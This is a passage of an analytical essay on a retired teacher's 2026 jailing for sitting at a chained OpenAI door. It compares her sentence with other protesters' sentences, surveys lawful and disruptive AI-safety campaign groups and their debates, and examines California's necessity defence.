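OpenAI's conduct is more informative. The company called the police, and Altman's lawyers fought the subpoena that would have made him a witness. As the case neared trial, the company also had reason to worry about its staff, and on 21 November 2025 it locked down its offices after threats that the authorities believed had come from Kirchner. But that was nine months after the blockade, and Kirchner had already broken with StopAI, so it can't help justify charges against Kaufmyn for sitting at a door in February.

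OpenAI may benefit from staying silent, because publicly demanding jail for a retired teacher would look vindictive, and asking for mercy might encourage another blockade. But its silence also means that nobody from the company has publicly explained what harm the chain caused, if any, beyond the need to call the police.

### Whether jail was too much

On 19 August, while Kaufmyn was in jail, the Human Rights Research Center condemned her imprisonment. Its statement, which opens Khan (2026), *AI Safety Protester Jailed as Political Pressure and Public Backlash Over AI*, called for protecting peaceful protest and free expression and urged the authorities to ensure that activists "are not disproportionately punished for exercising these fundamental rights".

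Some prominent AI researchers were just as critical. IBTimes UK reported that Russell said Kaufmyn "stood up for her beliefs and is being punished", and that letting private companies create substantial risks for private gain was more unreasonable. Max Tegmark, a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, called the trial farcical because it sent a peaceful 69-year-old protester to jail while the executives who admit their products could wipe out humanity stay free. Holdo (2026) quotes him with approval in *Can AI tolerate a disruptive democracy?* and writes that many people feel Kaufmyn did what every citizen should be doing.

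The prosecutors do not appear to have answered the Center directly, but their case suggests a reply. The Center's statement treats the whole event as free expression, although Khan describes protesters chaining and locking the doors. The statement also leaves out that officers offered to let the protesters use the sidewalk. If Kaufmyn could have said everything she wanted to say from the sidewalk, a few feet away, the court punished her for what she did besides speaking.

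Jenkins could not have removed the striking contrast Tegmark draws, because she had nothing to charge Altman with. No criminal statute forbids a company to build an AI system merely because it might one day be catastrophic. If the lack of such a law is a scandal, legislators are to blame, as Kaufmyn herself now argues outside City Hall.

None of this shows that 14 days was the right sentence. Kaufmyn was nonviolent, she did not flee the police, and the public hardly needed protection from her. A fine or community service would have marked the offence. The prosecutors could reply that a fine would have been little more than a fee for blocking the door. Kaufmyn had told Gazetteer SF that she was "willing to accept the consequences", and brief spells in jail over earlier protests had not deterred her. Jenkins similarly sought custody in the bridge case in the hope that it would deter others.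 The Center did not suggest a proportionate penalty, so other protesters' sentences are the best available test.

### How her sentence compares

Kaufmyn's sentence was light compared with the maximum the law allowed. She faced up to a year in jail and received 14 days, less than 4% of that, and she could expect to serve only half her sentence. She had predicted 30 days. But the maximum is a poor basis for comparison, because courts rarely impose it on peaceful protesters.

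The longest jail terms in recent Bay Area cases went to two animal rights activists who took birds from farms or a poultry plant in Sonoma County, north of San Francisco. Fortune's *Gen Z activist gets jail time for liberating chickens from Perdue plant* (2025) covers Zoe Rosenberg, who was 23 at sentencing. Plant Based News covers Wayne Hsiung, who, like Kaufmyn, relied on the necessity defence.

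| Defendant | What they did | Convictions | Sentence | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kaufmyn | Sat at the chained door of a closed office | Four misdemeanours, one of which the judge dismissed, according to her lawyer | 14 days, about seven to serve; fines and fees or 128 hours of community service; stay-away order | Gazetteer SF |
| Seven Golden Gate Bridge protesters | Blocked southbound traffic for four hours | Several misdemeanours, including false imprisonment | 30 days, up to half of it on a work programme; six months' probation; about $1,300 in fines | KALW |
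| Rosenberg | Took four chickens from a poultry plant | Felony conspiracy, trespass and other charges | 90 days | Fortune |
| Hsiung | Took 70 ducks and chickens from two farms | Felony conspiracy and misdemeanour trespass | 90 days; two years' probation | Plant Based News |

The Sonoma sentences are a weak comparison for Kaufmyn's, though they make hers look mild. Rosenberg and Hsiung took animals that belonged to someone else, and juries convicted both of a felony. Prosecutors and judges in another county handled their cases. Rosenberg may also have spent much less than 90 days in jail, since KQED's headline was "Berkeley Animal Rights Activist Sentenced to 30 Days in Jail." The court may have let her serve the rest some other way.

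The Golden Gate Bridge case is closer to Kaufmyn's, because the same District Attorney prosecuted it in the same city and the court sentenced the defendants a week after she went to jail. The charges were much more serious, however. The false imprisonment convictions concerned drivers who could not leave, and the conspiracy charge carried up to 15 years in prison, though prosecutors dropped it after the jury deadlocked. One defendant, Sara Cantor, had a role a little like Kaufmyn's. She acted as the group's liaison with the police and did not lock herself to anything. The jury convicted her, too, of refusing to disperse, and she received the same 30-day sentence as the others.

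The bridge protesters expected to serve no more than about 15 days each after credit for time already served, according to Scripps News' *Felony charges dropped against Golden Gate Bridge protesters*. Kaufmyn could expect to serve about seven days for a protest that, as far as anyone has shown, stranded nobody. David's *Golden Gate Bridge Palestine protesters were looking at over 5 years* (2026) puts the bridge protesters' jail time at less than 1% of their five-year maximum, whereas Kaufmyn's seven days were about 2% of hers. By either measure, the court was harder on her than the difference in harm would suggest.

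Part of the explanation may be that she went to trial. Jenkins charged 26 people over the bridge protest, and 19 of them avoided trial through diversion, which meant fines and community service. There is no public report that prosecutors offered Kaufmyn anything similar, and she might well have refused, since StopAI wanted to put its case to a jury. If she did turn down an offer, it is uncomfortable that some of her jail term was in effect punishment for insisting on a trial.

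The stay-away order is harder to defend than the jail term. The case against Kaufmyn was so strong because she could have protested on the sidewalk instead of blocking the doors, and the order probably bars her from that sidewalk.

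## Campaigners who share the fear but reject lawbreaking

The police gave Kaufmyn the option of moving to the sidewalk, and many campaigners who share her fear of superintelligence would have accepted. PauseAI makes its protesters promise to obey the law, ControlAI holds no demonstrations, and Stop the AI Race marches past the companies' offices. These groups largely agree with StopAI about the danger but disagree about what people who fear it can usefully do.

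### Pledges, briefings and marches

Joep Meindertsma, a Dutch entrepreneur, founded PauseAI in 2023. The group wants a worldwide halt to the most advanced AI development until people know how to do it safely and under democratic control, whereas StopAI wants a permanent ban. PauseAI asks protesters to accept a code of conduct that requires them to obey all local, regional and national laws and to follow police instructions that don't conflict with their rights or safety. Kaufmyn's refusal to move to the sidewalk would have broken that code.

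One reason for the rule is to protect PauseAI's reputation. The group lists looking reasonable among its values because people often dismiss its concerns as crazy, so members need to be "extra careful to not look crazy". Another reason is ethical. In April 2026, after the attack on Sam Altman's home, PauseAI's *Respectful dialogue will create the conditions for an AI pause* called violence morally wrong and said the group avoided stoking antagonism because doing so was unethical, whether or not it would work. PauseAI wants citizens, politicians and the industry to trust it enough to talk.

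These are good reasons to reject violence and abuse, but they apply much less to a quiet sit-in. PauseAI tends to write "lawful and peaceful" as if the two always went together, and gives no separate reason in its code for obeying trespass law.

Holly Elmore's PauseAI US also keeps to the law. She told Goldman that her group's demonstration and meetings with members of Congress in April 2026 were "democratic change through democratic means". But she is much harsher about the people who work at AI companies, and the international PauseAI has publicly broken with her group over attacks on people's character. In the comments on *PauseAI has officially disendorsed PauseAI US*, several readers thought PauseAI had gone too far by treating such attacks as a breach of nonviolence. One said PauseAI had become overcautious because a major funder of AI safety work, the Survival and Flourishing Fund,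 had refused to pay for any advocacy or for anything resembling a call for violence. If he is right, a group that depends on such donors has a financial reason to avoid blockades.

ControlAI tries to persuade lawmakers directly. *A brief guide to the groups protesting over AI* (2025), from the AI newsletter Transformer, calls this an "inside game". The group once hired a blimp to fly over an international AI summit, but its most notable success was getting members of both houses of the British Parliament to sign a statement on the risk of extinction. Connor Leahy told Democracy Now! that the main obstacle was a lack of awareness, since most people he met in Congress had not heard about the problem and were often very concerned once they had. He wants governments to make building superintelligence a crime, like building a nuclear bomb.

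Leahy's method depends on lawmakers acting once they understand the danger. Kaufmyn, who says corporations run the world, has less reason to expect that, because a legislator can understand the danger and still side with the companies.

Stop the AI Race makes its demands of the companies in public. In March 2026, nearly 200 people rallied outside Anthropic's San Francisco headquarters to call on Dario Amodei to commit publicly to a pause, then marched to OpenAI and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, according to Futurism's *Protestors Outside Anthropic Warn of AI That Keeps Improving Itself*. Michaël Trazzi, one of the organisers, called it the biggest AI safety protest in American history. A London march that February drew more than 300 people, according to PauseAI (2026), whose British branch helped to organise it.

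The groups overlap more than their rules suggest. StopAI took part in the March protest, as did Guido Reichstadter, who had locked the chain on OpenAI's door. People willing to break the law will usually join a lawful march as well, but PauseAI's rule stops its protesters from joining unlawful ones.

### Yudkowsky's argument for law

Eliezer Yudkowsky has warned about superintelligence for more than twenty years and co-wrote the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* (Yudkowsky, 2026) argues that only an enforced international ban can stop the race to build superintelligence. He posted the essay on 13 April 2026, three days after someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Altman's home, and aimed it at people who thought violence might help.

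He argues that a ban has to hold everywhere because a superintelligence could kill people on the other side of the planet. If Iceland alone allowed companies to build one, nobody in California would be any safer. He proposes a treaty to gather the expensive chips that large AI systems need into a limited number of data centres under international supervision. States would enforce it, as a last resort with a conventional airstrike on a data centre that violated it. He admits that this is force but says people could learn the rules and avoid it, as they avoid jail by paying their taxes. As a precedent, he cites the control of nuclear weapons, on which the United States and the Soviet Union cooperated despite hating each other.

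He then argues that stopping any one person or company achieves almost nothing. If the head of Google DeepMind tried to close the laboratory, Google would replace him. If a government ruined one AI company, its rivals would buy the chips. Blocking one coal-fired power station at least leaves a little less carbon dioxide in the air, but he says shutting down 5% of AI research would not save 5% of the people, because everyone would still die, only slightly later.

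This is a strong objection to a blockade meant to stop the work. It would apply even if StopAI had thousands of members and closed OpenAI for good, because Anthropic, Google and the Chinese laboratories would carry on. It also answers Kaufmyn's question to her listeners, whom she asked to imagine believing that everyone might die within three years. Yudkowsky asks how sure a parent would have to be that a child had terminal cancer before starting to kill puppies. Killing puppies doesn't cure cancer, so the parent's certainty makes no difference.

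But the objection is much weaker against a blockade meant to help win a ban. A lawful march doesn't stop AI either. PauseAI marches in the hope of moving governments, and StopAI can defend sitting in front of a door in the same way. Yudkowsky's title is about what could stop the companies, and it leaves open how people might get such a law passed. In his essay he rejects unlawful violence and doesn't discuss nonviolent blockades. He does write that movements with nonviolent doctrines succeed more often. Some of the best known of these movements, including the American civil rights movement, broke laws on purpose.

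He also objects that unlawful violence frightens people because they cannot tell where it will come from next. That hardly applies to a group that announces a protest to the press and waits on the ground for the police, though an employee who found the exit chained might still be frightened.

Some readers of Yudkowsky's essay wanted more on what people should do if governments fail them. One accepted that predictable punishment is better than vigilantism but denied that only a state can provide it, citing the English Parliament's war against Charles I. Another asked what should happen when lawmakers refuse to act and the technology companies have the money to keep it that way. Somebody replied that fighting the American and Chinese armed forces would be much harder than winning in the legislature. That is true and rules out violence, but it doesn't apply to someone who only wants to sit in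 a doorway until the police arrive.

### The forum debate on blockades

Supporters of AI safety were arguing about blockades on their forums long before Kaufmyn's trial. In one early discussion, after the Future of Life Institute's open letter of March 2023 called for a six-month pause, a writer asked why nobody was using direct action to get one. The suggestions included slow marches, roadblocks, occupying AI offices and sabotaging computing equipment, and most came from the British climate movement. The replies contained most of the objections that people still make to StopAI.

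People worried most about credibility. One reply said a blockade might make AI safety research look crazy and fix the public's attention on the killer robots of the *Terminator* films. This was a serious concern in 2023, when few people had heard the argument that AI could cause human extinction and a first impression could stick. A commenter on *PauseAI has officially disendorsed PauseAI US* argued that restraint can damage credibility too, because if campaigners tell people that companies are about to kill them and then ask only for a debate, listeners will conclude that the campaigners don't believe it. Another forum writer thought the fear of backfiring was overrated and that, short of violence or destruction, a clumsy protest would at worst make no difference. The first argument may explain why reporters find a jailed grandmotherly teacher more interesting than a signed statement, but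 their interest doesn't show that the public believes her. The second is a prediction about public opinion, which experiments can test.

A subtler objection was that the least cautious person ends up acting for everyone, which philosophers call the unilateralist's curse. Suppose that 20 groups each consider a blockade that would harm the cause, and that each has a 5% chance of wrongly judging it helpful. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one goes ahead is about 64%. The forum's remedy was to consult more people and give weight to their doubts before acting. StopAI's founders did roughly the reverse when they started their own group after Elmore expelled them from PauseAI over its ban on illegal protests.

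The writer who had proposed direct action asked whether the same reasoning would rule out protests against oil companies. The critic said it wouldn't, because experts broadly agree that more carbon dioxide is bad and because there had already been so many climate protests that another was unlikely to set the tone. By late 2026 the second reason mostly no longer set AI protests apart, since hundreds of people had marched against AI companies and several had gone on hunger strike. The curse also doesn't specify who gets a veto. *Holly Elmore's Shortform* describes a critic who wanted the community to have "mechanisms" against "unilateral action" after Elmore made a mistake in describing one of her protests. Elmore called the idea silly. A rule that lets cautious people block anything they dislike would have stopped PauseAI as well as StopAI.

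Campaigners who want to keep talking to AI companies and legislators could lose that access if protesters break the law. Engineers who have to step over protesters may become hostile to safety work in general. One commenter on the PauseAI split suggested that safety researchers inside the companies could write papers for PauseAI to show politicians, but thought they would stop helping a movement that wanted to put them on trial. PauseAI's British branch already has access to legislators. According to *One year of PauseAI UK*, it sent every member of Parliament a memo before a debate on AI and drafted some of the speeches. In February 2026, it also helped run a conference in the European Parliament, where the speakers included Stuart Russell and Brando Benifei, a main architect of the European Union's AI Act.

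Activists reply that access is worth little without pressure. One said that politicians often ask lobbyists where the protests are if the issue is so important. Another reader asked why PauseAI wanted the companies included in discussions at all, since their employees should have one vote each like everyone else. There is also little sign that StopAI has reduced more respectable groups' access. Leahy has testified to Congress, and PauseAI held its conference in the European Parliament a year after StopAI chained OpenAI's door. Legislators can easily tell the groups apart, especially when PauseAI US says publicly that it has not worked with StopAI since StopAI's founding. One commenter thought the movement might have room for a "good cop, bad cop" routine, in which the confrontational group makes the polite one easier to deal with.

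The remaining objection is that the movement's demands are too narrow to attract a mass following. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* (2026) describes the crowd at the March protest in San Francisco as mostly male, very earnest and nearly all white, with signs that only insiders would understand, including one with the wish that the companies' chips would "chip and shatter". The crowd was small enough to fit into a couple of local train carriages, although many people in the city are angry at AI companies.

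Lawful groups can also have too narrow a message, though some have tried to broaden theirs. Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’* (2026) reports that PauseAI's chief executive, Maxime Fournes, told the crowd at the London march that they had different concerns, from labour and art to democracy and safety, but had all concluded that AI should slow down. In March 2026 PauseAI and ControlAI both endorsed *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), alongside the American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA and the Congress of Christian Leaders. By then Kaufmyn and her colleagues had also added jobs, surveillance and war to their message. A blockade may still make such alliances harder, since a teachers' union or a church has to consider legal risk and members who never agreed to be associated with lawbreaking.

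### The complaint that lawful campaigners are too timid

StopAI has often been rude to others who worry about AI. In February 2025, a StopAI protester jumped on stage at a conference of effective altruists, whose movement provides much of the money for AI safety. The speaker chaired a trust that helps to govern Anthropic. According to Transformer, the protester called the speaker a murderer and the audience cowards, in cruder words. That April, a protester shouted at an event with Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI scientist who has also warned of the danger. StopAI has also criticised Yudkowsky on social media.

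The insults reflect a disagreement about how quickly change must come. During his 2022 bridge protest in Washington, Reichstadter said that civil resistance was how people would get radical change "in the shortest time necessary", Morgan reports. He and Sam Kirchner later bonded over using the same methods against AI. On Kaufmyn's timetable, even a law-abiding campaign is useless if it needs ten years to change the law.

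Campaigners who don't trespass also share some of this impatience with moderation. One forum writer pointed to SB 1047, a 2024 California bill that would have required developers of the largest models to write safety procedures and undergo yearly audits. AI companies fought it, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. The writer concluded that the movement had gained nothing by asking for little, but proposed a lawful remedy, which was to organise in unions, churches and town halls.

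Lawful protest also has trouble getting noticed. *Reflections on PauseCon 2026*, a participant's account of a PauseAI gathering, describes its protest as well organised and good for solidarity, but says it drew little outside attention. Drastic protest can also fail to reach outsiders. In *Hunger strike in front of Anthropic by one guy*, a critic argued that a hunger strike could not force Anthropic to do anything and would mostly impress people who already agreed. Several news outlets covered Reichstadter's 30-day fast, so the critic was too pessimistic about attention, but Anthropic did not respond.

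Valerie Sizemore, one of StopAI's five co-leaders in April 2026, offered a different defence, telling Goldman that nonviolent organising mattered even more after the attack on Altman's home because it could "give people something other than violence to do". PauseAI gives almost the same reason for its lawful work, saying that it offers hope to people who have lost faith in democracy. Writing to a senator would probably satisfy some of these people, while others would need something more direct, such as a sit-in.

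### After Kaufmyn went to jail

The movement's leaders debated tactics little after Kaufmyn was sentenced, and those who spoke up mostly objected to the punishment. Supporters called her the "Rosa Parks of AI risk", according to Note's *The first anti-AI protester to be jailed has a message*, though Parks broke the segregation rules she opposed, while Kaufmyn does not object to trespass law. Russell and Max Tegmark defended her. Tegmark is president of the Future of Life Institute, which Goldman describes as PauseAI's largest single funder. His sympathy suggests that the division between lawful and unlawful campaigners is less bitter among their patrons than among the activists, though a person can oppose her jailing without approving of the trespass.

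Democracy Now! played Kaufmyn's recording from jail before interviewing Leahy, but the interview moved straight to AI and he said nothing about what she had done. Elmore, Fournes and Yudkowsky do not appear to have commented prominently on her sentence, though one of them may have posted something that reporters missed. Yudkowsky's essay came out two months before the verdict, and most of the forum arguments are older. Both are objections to blockades in general rather than judgments of Kaufmyn.

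By the end of 2026, the movement had grown but was no closer to agreement. *From hunger strikes to human barricades* (Pho, 2026), a 2 December article for the local news site Mission Local, described a gap between how urgent AI safety advocates say the danger is and how open they are to drastic measures. That day, 22-year-old Elliot Callender was on the tenth day of a hunger strike outside Anthropic. Protesters had also blockaded the company in November.

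Drastic measures need not be illegal, which narrows the gap but doesn't close it. Callender's fast is among the most drastic forms of protest, but it is legal. He wants Anthropic to stop developing AI, especially AI that improves itself. *A Hunger Strike Against Self-Improving AI* (Davis, 2026) reports that he also wants the company to spend at least 80% of its cash and revenue on lobbying for a treaty. Yudkowsky wants the same kind of treaty.

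Jacob Coxon is as alarmed as Kaufmyn and has a similar timetable in mind, but he has turned to politics. He resigned as a researcher at Anthropic in September, warning that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. On 19 November, the day the company's shares began trading, he spoke outside its headquarters to protesters who wanted a ban on AI that builds AI. He told AFP, in *"Dingue" de voir l'IA aux mains de géants privés* (2026), that too little time was left for safety research and that only political action would slow the companies down.

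*Live disagreements with people around me* (Grace, 2026) shows how cautious some of the movement's insiders remained. On 10 November, Katja Grace, an AI researcher, complained that people around her worried far too much about regulating AI too heavily and treated the public as a "wild and crazy god" that it would be dangerous to wake. She thought involving the public was not very dangerous. A blockade has few defenders in circles where people still argue about whether to address the public at all.

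In Britain, by contrast, PauseAI organised the London march with Pull the Plug, a group that favours disruption and that one of Extinction Rebellion's founders helped to set up. That autumn Pull the Plug members burst into a technology industry dinner with a banner while a fellow activist filmed them. Formosa Deportiva's *Pull the plug* (2026) puts the group's membership at about 300 and says that other AI campaigns have rejected direct action. PauseAI has grown faster. It received 681 volunteer sign-ups in the week of Coxon's warning alone, more than twice Pull the Plug's membership. Signing up is much easier than taking part in a disruptive protest. Alarming news about AI probably did more to recruit those volunteers than PauseAI's good conduct, but they still went to a group that asks them to obey the law.

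## Whether California law excuses a blockade

California's necessity defence sometimes excuses people who break the law to prevent something worse, but it was unlikely to excuse Kaufmyn. In *People v. Waters*, a 1985 case about a prison escape, a state appeals court explained that the defence matters only after the prosecution has proved every element of the crime. Until then, Kaufmyn's fear of human extinction could only help the prosecutors, because it gave her a motive to interfere with OpenAI's business.

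### The four charges

Interfering with a business was probably the hardest charge to prove. Section 602.1 of the California Penal Code applies to someone who intentionally interferes with a lawful business "open to the public" by obstructing or intimidating its customers or the people trying to work there. The person must also refuse to leave when the owner asks, or when a police officer asks on the owner's behalf. Kaufmyn clearly refused, since she stayed after OpenAI called 911 and the officers told the protesters to move. But the offices were closed that Saturday, so it is unclear whom she obstructed, and a company's headquarters usually isn't open to the public as a shop is. No published account explains how the prosecutors dealt with these problems. The defendants' own admissions may have helped, since KQED reported that all three readily admitted to stopping OpenAI's business.

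Section 602(k), trespass with intent to interfere with a business, is easier to prove because the trespasser doesn't have to obstruct anybody, only enter someone else's land intending to obstruct a lawful business there. The protesters arrived with a chain and a padlock, and Kirchner announced through his bullhorn that they would try to prevent OpenAI from building AGI. Kaufmyn didn't say this herself, but she then sat down in front of the door he had been talking about. Reichstadter's claim that OpenAI was "not a legitimate business" would not have helped her, because a business is lawful in this sense if no law forbids it.

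Section 407 defines an unlawful assembly as two or more people who gather to do something unlawful, or to do something lawful in a violent, boisterous or tumultuous way. Section 408 makes it a misdemeanour to take part. In 1973 the California Supreme Court held that a gathering with a lawful purpose is an unlawful assembly only if it is violent or about to turn violent. That ruling didn't help StopAI, because its members had gathered to trespass. Sitting together in front of a door they had no right to block was enough to make them an unlawful assembly.

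The charge under section 409, refusing to disperse, followed from the same facts, because prosecutors had to show only an unlawful assembly, not a riot. It is less clear that the police gave the required warning to leave. In the San Francisco District Attorney's summary, the officers' words about moving to the sidewalk sound more like an offer than an order. California doesn't prescribe the wording of a dispersal order, as long as a reasonable person would understand that the police were telling the group to leave. The jury evidently thought Kaufmyn had understood.

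All four charges arose from a single sit-in. California law generally bars courts from punishing the same act more than once, so four convictions would not normally lead to four jail terms.

### The charge that the judge dismissed

In August, IBTimes UK's *69-Year-Old AI Protester Jailed After Blocking OpenAI HQ* repeated Mishaan's statement that Judge Begert had dismissed the charge of interfering with a business. It credited local reporting, probably the Gazetteer SF article that quoted her, so it doesn't independently confirm the dismissal. Neither outlet explains the judge's reasoning beyond saying it concerned the First Amendment, which protects free speech and peaceful assembly.

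Section 602.1 exempts anyone on the premises who is "engaging in activities protected by" the state or federal constitution. Both constitutions protect chanting and making speeches in most places, but they don't protect chaining a door or, usually, staying on private property after the owner has asked you to leave. If a political motive were enough for the exemption, protesters could block any shop in California without breaking this law.

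Such an exemption may achieve little, as a recent case shows. Wayne Hsiung, the animal rights activist jailed over the removal of birds from Sonoma County farms, appealed against his convictions. The Court of Appeal ruled on 30 April 2026, less than six weeks before Jenkins announced Kaufmyn's verdict. Simpson reports in *California Court of Appeal Rejects “Necessity Defense” in Animal Rights Trespass Case* that the court upheld Hsiung's conviction for refusing to leave private property, although that offence has a similar exemption for constitutionally protected activity. California does protect some speech on private land, most famously in shopping centres. But in 2012 the state's Supreme Court declined to treat the area just outside a supermarket's entrance as a public forum, and an office doorway has an even weaker claim to be one.

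Begert may therefore have had a narrower concern. Reichstadter fastened the chain, and the office was closed. Prosecutors open their announcement by blaming Kaufmyn for the chaining, but in their summary of the trial evidence they name her only as someone who sat down and refused to move. A judge might reasonably have worried that the jury had convicted her of obstructing a business for taking part in a noisy protest outside it. Without a written ruling, this is a guess.

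The dismissal probably made little difference to her sentence. Interfering with a business carries at most 90 days in jail and a $400 fine, while each of the other three offences carries up to six months. The dismissal also gives other protesters little to rely on, because a trial judge's ruling does not bind other courts.

### What Kaufmyn had to prove

California judges explain the necessity defence to juries with a standard text, the Judicial Council of California's *CALCRIM No. 3403. Necessity* (2025). It requires a defendant to prove all of the following:

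1. She acted in an emergency to prevent significant bodily harm or evil to herself or someone else.
2. She had no adequate legal alternative.
3. Her acts did not create a greater danger than the one she avoided.
4. She actually believed that the act was necessary to prevent the harm.
5. A reasonable person would have believed this too in the circumstances.
6. She did not substantially contribute to the emergency.

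The prosecution must prove a crime beyond reasonable doubt, but the defendant must prove necessity. She has to show that each of the defence's six requirements was more likely than not met, a much lower standard than the prosecution's. If she fails to prove even one, the jury should reject the defence.

Kaufmyn must also persuade the judge to instruct the jury on necessity. The judge has to do so if the defendant asks and there is substantial evidence for the defence, meaning enough for a reasonable jury that believed it to find the defence proved. If the judge finds that any element lacks such evidence, the jurors may never learn that the defence exists.

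The necessity defence can work for people in ordinary trouble. The notes to the jury instruction cite a homeless man charged with sleeping in a park, who was entitled to have a jury consider it. Lack of sleep is arguably a serious harm, and he couldn't afford a legal place to sleep. Sleeping in the park also solved his problem that night. A few protesters sitting down for an afternoon could not prevent the harm Kaufmyn feared, and most of the difficulties with her defence follow from this.

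### Emergency, alternatives and reasonable belief

According to the Judicial Council's notes, the threatened harm in a necessity case lies in the "immediate future". Kaufmyn put the danger one to three years away. By her own estimate, then, locking a door that Saturday would not have prevented any harm that day.

Her best answer is that an emergency can begin long before anyone gets hurt. Someone who notices a crack in a dam doesn't have to wait for the water to reach the town before acting. Reichstadter made a similar point in November 2025 when he said that people were being pushed towards the edge of a cliff and "no one knows how close that edge is". If the last chance to stop superintelligence might come years before any deaths, waiting for immediate danger would be too late. This is a sensible way to think about risk, but it fits badly into a defence meant for sudden crises, partly because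 an emergency that lasts for years leaves time to try lawful alternatives.

StopAI's preparations made it harder to argue that the protesters had acted in an emergency. The group had published its plan for repeated blockades in October 2024 and told the press before the February protest that people would risk arrest. In Hsiung's case, the Court of Appeal thought that similar planning undermined any claim of an emergency. His group had consulted lawyers, hired a veterinarian and trained teams of activists, some of whom would wear biohazard suits. StopAI's planning was much simpler, but its protesters had also chosen the time and place themselves.

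The court's reasoning is a little unfair to careful people, because planning a rescue doesn't prove that the danger is unreal, and most of us would prefer a rescuer who had prepared. But planning does suggest that the rescuers had time to consider other options, which is probably where Kaufmyn's defence looked weakest to a court.

Kaufmyn's defence required her to show that no lawful alternative could adequately prevent the harm. Prosecutors emphasised the sidewalk, a few feet away, where she could have expressed her views lawfully. This alternative is less decisive than it seems, because standing there would not have prevented extinction either. The more serious alternatives were slower methods such as lobbying legislators, filing lawsuits, campaigning in elections and persuading more people to join a lawful protest.

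Kaufmyn had a somewhat better argument than Hsiung that no legal remedy was available. The Court of Appeal noted that a California statute lets private citizens complain of animal cruelty and obtain official action, and that there was no evidence Hsiung had used it. In February 2025 nobody could file an equivalent complaint about superintelligence, because no official had clear authority to shut OpenAI down over the risk of extinction.

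But if lobbying was inadequate because it had not stopped OpenAI, the blockade was inadequate too, since it delayed the company's work by little or nothing. Kaufmyn would have had to argue that the blockade would gain publicity and that publicity would lead to a ban. She would then be comparing one kind of campaign with another, and juries have little basis for finding that only an unlawful one could work.

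The requirement of a reasonable belief raises much the same problem. Thousands of scientists and engineers have said that they share some version of Kaufmyn's fear, so a jury could well have found the fear reasonable. But the test in the instruction is whether a reasonable person would have thought *the act* necessary to prevent the harm. Someone can believe that smoking is killing a friend without believing it necessary to chain the door of a tobacco shop. Even good testimony about the danger of AI would do little to show that a reasonable person would have thought the blockade necessary.

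### The easier parts of the defence

Kaufmyn's sincerity was hardly in doubt, since she had been saying the same thing for months and had made sacrifices to do so. Quartz's *Sam Altman got served with a subpoena onstage at a live event* also quotes a StopAI statement that its protests were meant to slow the company's "attempted murder of everyone". A prosecutor could still have argued that the protesters mainly wanted attention, which they had openly sought, and that people can think a protest worthwhile without thinking it necessary. That argument might sway a sceptical juror, but most of the evidence on this point favours her.

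She could also have shown fairly easily that the blockade did not create a greater danger than the one she feared. A chained door is a fire risk, but any plausible fire in a closed office would be a far smaller danger than the death of everyone on Earth. The instruction refers to the danger *avoided*, so on a strict reading even a small fire risk would be greater if the blockade avoided nothing. That reading would add little, because a blockade that avoided nothing would already have trouble meeting the other requirements.

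Nobody could seriously say that she had contributed to the emergency, unless teaching computing at a community college counts.

According to the Judicial Council's notes, the necessity defence is unavailable to people who try to interfere with someone else's exercise of a constitutional right, such as demonstrators at an abortion clinic. An anti-abortion activist who chained a clinic shut would therefore lose the defence without any inquiry into emergencies or alternatives. This limit did not affect Kaufmyn, as OpenAI does not appear to have claimed a comparable right. So California does not treat all causes identically, although Jenkins's argument for neutral prosecution might suggest that it does. The distinction depends on the rights of the people inside the blocked building, not on whether the prosecutor sympathises with the protesters.

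### How courts treat protesters who plead necessity

American courts have mostly been hostile to political protesters who plead necessity. The best known example is *United States v. Schoon*, decided in 1991 by the Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit, which hears federal appeals from California and other western states. About thirty people had entered a tax office in Tucson, Arizona, to protest American involvement in El Salvador. They chanted, splashed fake blood around the office and refused an order to leave. Three of them appealed their convictions because the trial judge had not let them argue necessity.

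The court ruled that necessity can never excuse indirect civil disobedience. It gave three reasons:

- A policy that the government has lawfully adopted is not, merely by existing, a harm that a court can weigh against a crime.
- Breaking an unrelated law is unlikely to end the policy, because somebody else still has to decide to change it.
- Protesters always have a lawful alternative, because they can try to persuade Congress.

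Kaufmyn's protest was indirect too, since she does not object to trespass law itself. If she had faced federal charges for blocking a federal building, *Schoon* would almost certainly have kept her defence from the jury. But the ruling interprets a federal defence, so it does not bind California's courts, which apply state law and may treat it as no more than persuasive authority.

The Tucson ruling would also have fitted her case imperfectly. The protesters there opposed a policy that elected officials had adopted, and the judges did not want a jury to overrule them. No legislature has voted to build superintelligence. A company is trying to build it, and the law has not forbidden the attempt, so an acquittal would have done less to overrule a democratic decision. But the judges' reasoning about cause and effect fully applies to StopAI, because chaining a door could stop superintelligence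 only by changing the minds of people with more power.

The least satisfying part of *Schoon* is its claim that protesters can always turn to Congress. Under that claim, a lawful alternative exists by definition, no matter how often people have tried it and failed. If a danger were a year away, writing to a representative might be useless. Courts seem to accept this problem because otherwise anyone who lost a political argument could ask a jury to overturn the result.

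Even without a blanket rule about indirect protest, a judge can keep the necessity defence from a jury. The Ninth Circuit's *5.8 Necessity (Legal Excuse)*, its model instruction for federal trials, says that a defendant may not put necessity to the jury unless the evidence, viewed as favourably to the defendant as possible, establishes every element. California's requirement of substantial evidence works in much the same way. In Hsiung's case, the Court of Appeal needed no blanket rule to reject necessity as a matter of law, because the planning and the unused complaint procedure were enough.

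In the Delta 5 trial, a climate case in Washington State, jurors heard evidence for a necessity defence that they could not legally apply. The defendants were five people who had blocked railway tracks to protest against oil trains. According to The Stranger (2016), the judge, Anthony Howard, first refused to allow the defence and then changed his mind. The jurors listened for three days to a climate scientist, an energy policy expert, a safety consultant, a doctor and a railway whistleblower, but Howard then declined to instruct them to consider necessity. They convicted the protesters of trespass but acquitted them of obstructing a train.

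The clearest example of a climate case in which jurors did get to decide is British. Six Greenpeace activists stood trial in 2008 for painting on the chimney of the Kingsnorth coal-fired power station in Kent. James Hansen, a leading American climate scientist, testified for them, much as Russell later did for Kaufmyn, and the jury acquitted them. But they relied on a statutory defence for people who damage property to protect other property. An honest belief that the property needed immediate protection could be enough for that defence, even if the belief was unjustified. California also requires the belief to be reasonable. StopAI therefore had some reason to hope for an acquittal, but the most encouraging precedent came from a country with a more generous test.

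### A defence based on misunderstanding the law

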